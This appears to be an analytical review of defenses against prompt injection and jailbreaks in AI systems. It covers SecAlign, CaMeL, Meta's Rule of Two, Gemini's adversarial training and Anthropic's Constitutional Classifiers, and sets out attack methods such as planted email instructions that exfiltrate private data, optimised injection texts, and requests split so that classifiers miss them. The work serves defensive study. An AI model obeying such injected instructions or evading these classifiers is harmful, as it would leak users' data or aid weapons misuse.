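A fixed block is narrower than Spotlighting but more dependable, because an attacker's text, however persuasive, cannot make the software load a blocked image. However, engineers can block only the routes they know about. Microsoft describes covert channels, in which an attacker learns something from whether the agent used a certain tool.

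The main change between the paper and Microsoft's later security advice is therefore how much depends on Spotlighting. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* advises customers to expect some attacks to succeed and says that no single solution is enough. Microsoft had already taken this position in July 2025, three months before Nasr and colleagues published their retest, so the retest weakened the paper's reported figure more than it weakened the company's security plan.

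### StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign

Spotlighting relies on a model's existing ability to follow instructions about marked text. StruQ and its successors instead train the model to ignore instructions in a field reserved for outside data. The application has to put outside data in that field, and the software that assembles the input keeps it there.

*SecAlign* builds on this separation with preference training, which shows a model a better and a worse answer to the same input. Meta-BAIR Commons, a research program of Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, supported the work. Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a user who asks for a recipe. The data field contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The better answer is an omelette recipe and the worse one is about yoga. For an input $x$ and an answer $a$, let

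$$r(a) = \log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)},$$

where $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer and $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original. If $a^+$ is the better answer and $a^-$ the worse one, training minimizes

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[r(a^+) - r(a^-)]\big).$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly differences between the two models affect the loss, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so the part in parentheses is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the trained model favors the recipe over the yoga answer more than the original does.

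A question about yoga is harmless, so the model has to learn to ignore it based on where it appears. This matters for prompt injection because an attacker may ask for something ordinary, such as sending an email.

*SecAlign* reported a negligible loss of usefulness. Chen and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later corrected this after a larger model trained with the method failed at nearly all of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. They found that the original training had always put the unwanted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction in its input. In AgentDojo this was often the user's real request, and the model returned an empty answer. No attack in AgentDojo's static test succeeded against this model, but a model that fails to act on most requests is also unlikely to carry out an attacker's instructions.

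Meta-SecAlign made two changes to the training. First, it moved about half of the unwanted instructions to the beginning of the data, which alone raised the share of completed tasks from 15.5% to 84.5%. Second, it took the better and worse answers from the original model, so that training would not change the model's general style. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-5's answers instead, the model completed 57.7% of the tasks, and static attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 1.9% when they used the original model's answers.

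The 84.5% is also well above the 59.8% of tasks that the original Llama model completed, but Chen and colleagues found that this improvement was specific to Llama 3.3. The original model often failed to call a tool or got stuck in a loop, and the researchers do not know why the training fixed this. Their result for Qwen3.6-27B is probably more typical. Its share of completed tasks fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%, while the success rate of static attacks fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

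The threat model assumes that an attacker can write anything in the data field but cannot move text to another field, so the application has to know which text to trust. Chen and colleagues did not test attacks that spread related instructions over several messages, and the training uses only simple, fixed injections.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes prompt injection as "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs", and the rule does not depend on a model's ability to resist attacks. Meta recommends several of its own tools alongside the rule, including the PromptGuard detector, but does not mention Meta-SecAlign.

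Meta's example is an email assistant with all three of the abilities that the rule tells developers not to combine: it reads messages from strangers, has access to private emails and can send replies. A spam message could instruct it to collect private emails and send them to the attacker. The developer can prevent this by taking away any one of the three abilities:

- If the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, the attacker's instructions never reach it.
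- If it works in a test environment without real private data, it has nothing valuable to steal.
- If it can write only to trusted recipients, or needs a person to check each draft, the stolen emails cannot reach the attacker.

Each option makes the assistant less useful. For example, an assistant that reads only messages from friends cannot help with most of a typical inbox. Meta allows an agent to switch between combinations of abilities during a session if the switch cannot complete an attack. An agent might browse the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems.

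In the Meta-SecAlign paper, Chen and colleagues measure how often a model resists hidden instructions. Meta's Rule of Two is instead meant to limit the damage when the model fails to resist them, and Meta reports no attack success rate for it. The rule also shifts responsibility from the model to the developer, who has to judge correctly which sources are trustworthy and which data is sensitive.

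Meta acknowledges that a user may approve a harmful action without reading the warning, and that human approval doesn't suit agents that work in the background. The rule also doesn't cover less serious results of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer. It is still more useful for deciding what to deploy than a low attack success rate on a static benchmark, because developers can use it to see what an attacker could do after a successful injection.

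### Google's training of Gemini

Google was unusually direct about the limits of its training. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who plant text in an email or calendar event. The attackers intend the text to make Gemini send them private information from the conversation, such as a passport number, when the user asks for a summary.

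The attacker does not know what the user and Gemini have discussed, so one text has to work in many conversations. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker wants

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_{u,d}\left[A\big(M(u,d,x),\,d\big)\right],$$

where $x$ is the planted text, $u$ the user's request, $d$ the private data and $M$ Gemini's response. $A$ is 1 if the response contains a working command that sends the data to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. Shi and colleagues used invented conversations to develop the attacks and measured their success on 500 others. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash with no defense, they could create a highly successful text for less than $10.

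Shi and colleagues then tested eight defenses on Gemini 2.0, with three attack methods for each. Spotlighting helped only marginally, even against attacks developed on the undefended model. In 16 of the 24 combinations, an adaptive attack did at least as well as one developed on the undefended model. They suspect it did worse in the other eight because some defenses gave the search for attacks a poor signal without stopping the attacks that would work, as obfuscated gradients had done with image classifiers.

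For Gemini 2.5, Google added adversarial training. Researchers used their own attacks to find texts that worked, paired them with safe responses, and trained the model on the results. They first replayed 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. They then developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5:

| Scenario | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
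|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP, natural language | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic, natural language | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search, random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP, natural language | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic, natural language | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search, random tokens | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from about 89% to 42%. But an attacker would choose the most effective method, which still succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario. Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive tests, they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

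A plain warning helped much more in this scenario. When Shi and colleagues followed the outside text with an instruction not to reveal private information, the attack's success rate fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. But people sometimes want an agent to share private information, for example to give an airline their passport number. The researchers think the warning probably works so well because their test is simple: the attacker only has to get the agent to take one extra action.

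The tests left out the other protections in Google's public products, so the rates do not apply directly to ordinary users. In the paper, the researchers advise developers to use adversarial training but never to rely on it alone.

Newer models do much better on some static tests. On AgentDojo, Chen and colleagues measured attack success rates of 27.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. But on SEP, which tests instruction following without agent tools, Gemini 3 Pro followed the injected instruction 74.6% of the time and GPT-5 did so 52.6% of the time. Google and OpenAI seem to have made their models better at refusing suspicious actions without teaching them to distinguish instructions from data more generally.

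### CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), from Google DeepMind research in 2025, treats the language model as a part of the system that an attacker may control. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that builds on it, describes how the original works:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request but no outside content. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A quarantined model reads outside content and extracts the values that the plan needs. It cannot use tools or give instructions to the privileged model.
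3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every value with its source and the people allowed to read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the action.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a budget to the person named in some meeting notes. The plan is to find the notes, extract the address, find the budget and send it. An attacker who can edit the notes cannot add a step, because the privileged model wrote the plan without reading them. But the attacker could replace the address. The labels show that the address came from the notes and that only certain people may read the budget, so a suitable policy will block sending it to anyone else.

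CaMeL offers a different kind of assurance from a low attack success rate. If its interpreter and policies work correctly, hidden text cannot change the plan or send data where the policies forbid it. Rewording the hidden text does not help the attacker, because the software that enforces the rules does not interpret natural language.

Tallam and Miller (2025), writing from the perspective of a security company, discuss several limits of this guarantee in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. CaMeL assumes that the user's request is safe, so it does not protect someone tricked into pasting an attacker's instructions. It also does not check the final text that the user reads, so a malicious document could still produce a misleading summary, or one that persuades the user to do something harmful.

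Information can also leak through side channels, which reveal a secret without sending it directly. For example, an outsider might learn something from how long a program runs, how often it repeats a step or whether it stops with an error. The protection also depends on how well people write the policies, and Tallam and Miller expect large organizations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules.

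CaMeL also makes an agent less useful. According to Tallam and Miller, it completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks in 2025. They attribute many of the failures to treating all untrusted data as equally risky. Using two models adds delay. At the one to two seconds per request they cite for GPT-4, checking ten emails separately could take more than ten seconds. They suggest stricter checks for sending money than for reading a calendar, but they do not test how this would affect CaMeL's security.

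### CaMeL's influence on Chrome

Chrome uses a looser version of the idea. The browser can carry out tasks on websites for a user, such as filling a shopping cart. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that the main Gemini model reads web pages to decide what to do next, which makes it "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection. Google uses techniques like Spotlighting to make the model prioritize the user's instructions, although Google researchers had found Spotlighting weak.

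A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks each proposed action. It receives information about the action but not the web page, and rejects actions that do not serve the user's goal. Parker says CaMeL partly inspired this design.

CaMeL fixes the plan before any model reads outside content and enforces its policies with ordinary software, whereas Chrome's planner reads the page first and another language model, the critic, judges the result. Chrome's agent can therefore respond to what it finds on a website, but it relies on a judgment that may be wrong instead of CaMeL's guarantee. For example, a hijacked planner might order the wrong product from the right shop, and the critic might miss the error because it has not seen the page.

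Chrome's design also restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task, with one list of sites it may only read and another of sites where it may also click or type. Google first released a simpler version with only the second list. Another check stops the agent from opening web addresses it made up, unless they are known public ones, because an invented address could carry private data. The user must confirm before the agent visits certain banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password.

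Parker claims that these layers make attacks "difficult and costly". He gives no attack success rate, but says Google continuously tests the system with automated attacks and will pay outside researchers up to $20,000 for serious breaches.

In August 2026, Berschadski, a product director for Chrome, made stronger claims to business customers in *Future Mode Part 2*. Parker had written that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase or message. Berschadski wrote that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action. He also wrote that the critic "vetoes the action instantly" if someone tries to hijack the agent with an injection, and that Google's testing is meant to make its defenses "ironclad".

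Berschadski gives no test results to support the stronger wording. Google may have improved the system in the eight months between the two articles, but Berschadski describes the same kind of critic, still partly inspired by CaMeL. A customer could easily read that wording as a guarantee that every hijacked action will fail. CaMeL's fixed rules might justify such a guarantee for some actions, but a model's judgment cannot.

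### Instructions in the user's own prompt

An incident in early 2026 did not fit the usual threat model for these defenses. *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) reported that some companies had put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When a user clicked, the link passed the instructions to an AI assistant as part of a prompt. The instructions told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it, in order to influence the advice the user would get later.

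Microsoft called this "AI Recommendation Poisoning" and said that it had added protections to Copilot and was continuing to add more.

Spotlighting marks outside documents, Meta-SecAlign ignores instructions in the data field, and CaMeL trusts the user's request. None of them is designed for a link that enters an attacker's instructions as the user's own prompt. Blocking outgoing data would not help either, because the attacker doesn't need to steal anything. A fixed control could still help if it required the user's approval before an assistant saved anything from such a link to its memory.

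## Constitutional Classifiers, from prototype to production

Constitutional Classifiers are guard classifiers that defend against jailbreaks rather than prompt injections. Anthropic introduced them in early 2025 to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its Claude models. It has since tested, deployed and replaced several versions, and the most quoted results come from different ones.

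### Universal jailbreaks as the test

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks rather than every jailbreak. They define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and produces detailed, specific answers. They reasoned that an untrained person trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a trick that works on one question would not get that person far. A universal jailbreak would in effect remove the safeguards.

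Simon Willison (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a blog post from the day of the announcement, was disappointed by this choice because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal concerning gaps. He is right about any harm that requires only one or two answers, but the universal criterion makes more sense for a long weapons project. Others use it too. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a member of the UK AI Security Institute describes looking for universal jailbreaks in work with OpenAI and Anthropic.

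### How the classifiers work

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that describes permitted and forbidden content. For example, recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. Anthropic turns these rules into training data in several steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests in each category, with harmless and harmful answers.
2. Other programs translate and rephrase this text, or rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks.
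3. A language model invents further attacks, based on descriptions of existing techniques.
4. Researchers add ordinary harmless requests, so that the classifiers learn not to block them.

If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples, without waiting to collect real ones.

The 2025 design has an input classifier, which reads the user's prompt, and an output classifier, which reads Claude's reply as Claude writes it. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off as soon as this estimate passes a threshold.

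A reply that the system has stopped cannot start again, so the highest score so far matters more than the latest one. Sharma and colleagues built this into the training. If $s_t$ is the score at token $t$, the prediction they train is

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,s_t + \omega \max_{k \le t} s_k ,$$

where $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. Suppose the first three scores are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. At the start of training, the prediction at the third token is 0.2. By the end it is 0.8, because a real system with a threshold of, say, 0.7 would already have stopped at the second token. Using the maximum from the beginning can make training unstable, since the classifier then learns from only one token at a time.

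### The prototype

For the first large test, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (programs that pay outsiders to find security flaws), and invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by prototype classifiers. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The participants knew how the system was built. They had two months to find one jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000.

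A language model graded the answers against a list of details that an unguarded model typically gave. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. Participants usually learned which of their answers had passed and could then try once more.

None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When answers had to match the unguarded model's full detail, no report passed on more than five, though the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so Anthropic usually gives the figure as "over 3,000".

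The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues say that they had prioritized robustness and that the refusal rate was impractical.

The grader's mistakes probably made the prototype look somewhat weaker than it was. In many of the best-scoring reports, participants had reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or had obtained very long answers that happened to include enough of the listed details. But participants could claim their reward once they had half the detail, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger.

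One report did seem to succeed on all ten questions, but a programming error had let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues attributed this to the deployment and did not count it against the classifiers. The distinction would not matter to an attacker, and by May 2025 Anthropic had changed its position and was treating jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

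To connect the result to real harm, Sharma and colleagues imagine a weapons project with $N$ steps. Based on the best participant's record, they give an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and only partial information otherwise. If the steps are independent, the chance of detailed answers to all of them is

$$0.6^N ,$$

or about 0.6% for ten steps. They call the model illustrative, and it does leave out a good deal. An attacker can keep working on the steps that failed, and may need AI for only a few of them.

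### The updated version

The second half of the 2025 paper describes a different system, whose classifiers came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, and guarded the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues greatly extended the list of permitted content to reduce false positives, and narrowed the forbidden content to chemical weapons.

Anthropic tested this version with automated attacks. Its web page announcing the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), an increase that was not statistically significant. They also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

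| | Prototype | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Human red-teaming | 183 active participants, no universal jailbreak | None in the paper |
| Synthetic prompts | Not part of this test | Success cut from 86% to 4.4% |
| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more |
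| Extra computing | High | 23.7% |

So the system that withstood thousands of hours of human attacks was impractical, and nobody had yet reported a human test of the practical one. The paper's abstract calls the first system "early" and the second "enhanced". Anthropic's page opens by saying that the updated version achieved similar robustness "on synthetic evaluations", but further down it leaves out that qualification and says only that Anthropic had improved the system "to achieve a similar level of robustness". A news summary, *Anthropic develops robust defense against universal jailbreaks*, credited a single system with both the human result and the low overhead.

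The narrower subject also explains part of the low refusal rate. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's full range of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic, far below 44% but well above 0.38%.

The 86% starting figure also depends on how the prompts were chosen. The researchers had thrown out any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training, so the remaining attacks had a good chance of working. In a sample of the human participants' attempts, only about 14% got past Claude without classifiers, and the prototype's two classifiers cut that to 0.5%. Both tests show a large improvement, but neither starting figure measures how often jailbreaks work in general.

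### The public demo

On February 3, 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days later, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to succeed on all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The participant count includes only people who passed the first question, so others may have tried and failed. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and that a second was borderline, because the second participant had to supply parts of the last answer and change the approach for some other questions. The other two got detailed answers to every question,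 but their methods did not count as universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

The demo took fewer hours than the prototype test and still produced a universal jailbreak. It is hard to say why, because several things had changed at once. The demo had eight questions instead of ten, all on one subject, and an automated grader told participants right away whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have no such grader and would have to test an answer by following its instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real product it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed weaknesses as they appeared. These are fair reasons to expect a product to do better, although a real attacker would also have more than a week.

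The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that a corrected rerun would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions, and regraded the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

The claim changed within weeks. In January, the paper reported that no red-teamer had found a universal jailbreak that gave answers close to an unguarded model's across most questions. On February 9, Jan Leike of Anthropic announced that someone had passed all eight levels, but wrote that "a universal jailbreak has yet to be found" (The Decoder, 2025). Four days later, Anthropic confirmed that someone had found one and concluded that the classifiers "can help mitigate these risks, especially if combined with other methods".

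This was only a partial retreat, because Anthropic had already warned on the original page that the classifiers might not prevent every universal jailbreak, and had recommended using other defenses alongside them. The demo ended the classifiers' record of no universal jailbreaks, which had been the strongest evidence for them. Anthropic added the dated results to the same page as the original claim, so readers who find the claim also find the correction.

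### The May 2025 deployment claim

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers of this kind, as part of protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy required ASL-3 protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic science background make or use such weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out.

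The policy required protections that made Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this to mean that the company had to identify the most likely routes by which AI could help someone obtain such a weapon, and put significant obstacles along them. It did not have to block every route or stop every attack.

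Anthropic expected a dangerous user to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so the main threat was a universal jailbreak that anyone could find online and that left Claude's abilities mostly intact. When it announced the protections, Anthropic said they were not meant to stop jailbreaks that are not universal, withhold single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, or prevent misuse unrelated to these weapons.

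Around the classifiers, Anthropic added several other measures:

- Slower, more powerful classifiers would look through past conversations for jailbreaks that the live ones had missed.
- A standing bug bounty would pay up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak.
- Outside firms would watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen account keys.
- Customers with a legitimate need, such as biology research, could apply for an exemption from the classifiers.
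- Engineers would retrain the classifiers when someone found a new jailbreak.

Anthropic tested the last measure on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming. It generated variations on the first half and trained a classifier on them, which cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Training took less than an hour, though deploying a new classifier could take days. The false positive rate on a set of difficult but harmless biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, so each fix may make the product a little worse for scientists.

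Much of the evidence for the deployed classifiers came from older versions. Anthropic cited the public demo, in which the four successful participants needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. It acknowledged that the classifiers it was deploying might be less robust than the ones in the demo, because they were smaller and it wanted fewer false positives from them. Before the release, it ran a new bounty that offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated version (Anthropic, 2025). That bounty and other red-teaming found several methods that could extract relevant information, usually of much lower quality than an unguarded model would give. Anthropic said it had effective fixes for these methods.

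In a static test, the new classifiers blocked 98.3% of the successful attacks from an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the older system.

In the report, Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". In a 30-day month, that allows for three to six days on which anyone could find a working one. Whether this is acceptable depends more on how attackers work than on the classifiers. An attacker who needs advice for months would repeatedly lose access, but one who could ask all the important questions in an afternoon would only have to wait for a day when a jailbreak was available. Anthropic thought the second case was less likely, but said that it was not confident of this and that its protection was weaker there.

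Few robustness claims describe what failure would look like in this much detail. The claim is also much weaker than many readers would infer from the word "robust".

### Changes after deployment

By February 2026, Anthropic had changed several of these measures, and it listed the changes in a risk report. It had repeatedly modified the classifiers to make them stronger and cheaper, usually running a dedicated bounty before large changes. It had also stopped much of the offline monitoring because the results were not useful enough to act on.

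The top reward had risen to $45,000, three times what the prototype's testers could earn, and an average of more than 100 people a month were taking part. The terms of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may not describe a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. This prevents attacks that still work from spreading, but it also means the public learns the results of the largest continuing test only when Anthropic chooses to report them.

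Exemptions had become a substantial part of the system. One large life-sciences company could have up to 10,000 of them. A version of Claude for people with US security clearances did not need the classifiers, and a few hundred other users also had exemptions. From November 2025, large organizations received exemptions for particular employees rather than for everyone at once. The protection for all these exempt users consists of vetting and controlled access, so a success rate measured against the classifiers does not apply to them.

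The deployment also had an unplanned gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covered an August 2026 risk report on the lapse. From May 2025 until April 2026, the biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms that Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, so they were not anonymous members of the public. Still, for eleven months the safeguard behind the deployment claim was missing from one of the routes into the model, and red-teaming the guarded route could not have revealed this.

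### Constitutional Classifiers++

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) began by attacking the older design again. They built a version with separate input and output classifiers, tuned it to refuse only 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats, and paid red-teamers to break it. The 2025 paper had no human test of the design at a practical refusal rate. The red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight test questions with at least half of an unguarded model's detail. Each jailbreak took an average of 27 hours to find.

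Each classifier checked only one side of the conversation, so attackers could evade them by breaking up a request, or having the model disguise its reply, until neither side looked harmful by itself. Such attacks also make the model less capable. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but only 32.3% with one of these attacks and 49% with another. The gap between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

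Three changes followed. The first was an exchange classifier, which judges each part of the reply together with the prompt that led to it. This fixed the blind spot but used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers.

The second change reduced the compute required. A small classifier screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a larger one, which decides whether to block it. Because the small classifier never blocks anything itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. It sent about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier.

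The third change replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which reads the activations that Claude produces anyway as it writes. This resembles the detector that Zou and colleagues had tried alongside circuit breakers in 2024. At each token, the probe calculates

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b ,$$

where $\psi_t$ is the list of activations from all of the model's layers, and $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training. A high $z_t$ means that the conversation looks harmful. The calculation is a single weighted sum, so it costs almost nothing. For one open model that Cunningham and colleagues use as an example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

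Training a probe for live use raises a difficulty. Two conversations might both open with the same question about cleaning a swimming pool, after which one turns to making a weapon. The training data labels the first conversation harmless and the second harmful, as wholes. An ordinary training method would push the probe toward a 50% estimate during the shared opening, although nothing in it is dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and give each token a weight proportional to

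$$e^{\bar z_t},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. A token with a score of 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can call the opening harmless at almost no cost, even in the conversation that later turns dangerous. If it confidently raises an alarm in a harmless conversation, the penalty is large.

In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision then uses both scores:

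$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}} .$$

Combining the probe with the small classifier works well because the two tend to make different mistakes. On stored jailbreaks, the pair did better than two separate classifiers combined.

Red-teamers attacked all four systems. Cunningham and colleagues count a single attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets a system to answer at least six of the eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

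| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per thousand attempts | Computing, older design = 100 | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

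The clearest result is the reduction in computing overhead. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the updated 2025 version. With overhead that low, a company has little financial reason to leave the classifiers off.

The evidence for greater robustness is thinner. In about 1,736 hours, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 on average. If vulnerabilities turn up independently, a system that was no better than the old one would still have had one or none with probability

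$$e^{-3.7}(1+3.7) \approx 0.12 .$$

So the new system is probably stronger, but the difference could be due to chance. The test conditions also differed somewhat, because the systems guarded different Claude models. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced half the questions and changed the rewards to favor universal attacks.

The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak also depends on how "universal" is defined. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes universal jailbreaks as ones that work on "a majority of target queries". The single high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six of eight, so it would count as universal under that definition. The claim holds only if a universal jailbreak must work on all eight. Bounty participants found no such jailbreak for the two-stage system, but according to a footnote, experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated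 tools.

Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's announcement suggests. Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. The announcement calls this an 87% drop from the original system, which is correct if the baseline is the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points. But the older design refused only 0.073% in the Cunningham paper's comparison, and the drop from that rate is about 32%. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

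The announcement also simplifies the history, saying that the first generation "came close" to preventing universal jailbreaks and that a bounty had found one. That one came from the public demo, and the paper being announced reports four more. The announcement describes the probe as harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate Claude's output more easily than its internal activations. That is plausible if the attacker can only send prompts. But attackers who can see a model's internals have beaten detectors of this general kind, as Derya and Sunar did with JBShield, so the advantage depends on Anthropic keeping the weights and the probe secret.

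### Later tests and the current promise

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The paper on the attack, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, concludes that defenders also need to monitor many interactions together.

Anthropic then automated its own red-teaming and, in October 2026, compared the automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three classifier generations, the system matched the best human submission in one and beat it in the other 23. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Thousands of hours of human effort had been the main evidence for every version since the prototype. If a program can now do better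 in two days, a clean record against people is much weaker evidence of what a well-equipped attacker could find.

Anthropic has extended the classifiers to new subjects, and on Claude Fable 5 it also uses them to block dangerous cybersecurity work. The distinction between universal and narrower jailbreaks is now publicly disputed. Willison (2026) noted that in June 2026 Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of its Claude Mythos model.

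Anthropic's formal commitment has become more modest. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy that had required the ASL-3 protections. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls this the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now promises to keep safeguards "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" on its most powerful models, but says it cannot guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers, because they will keep adapting.

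## Claude Fable 5 and the jailbreak that suspended it

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department put export controls on it after learning of a jailbreak, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone. It returned on July 1 with an additional classifier. The jailbreak was narrow, so it did not contradict Anthropic's earlier claim that no tester had found a universal one.

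### The claims at release

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software and combining them into complete attacks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave the first Mythos model to 12 American technology and financial companies in April so they could fix their software before attackers found the flaws. About 40 more companies received it later. On June 9, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners and Fable 5 to everyone. The main difference is that Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards.

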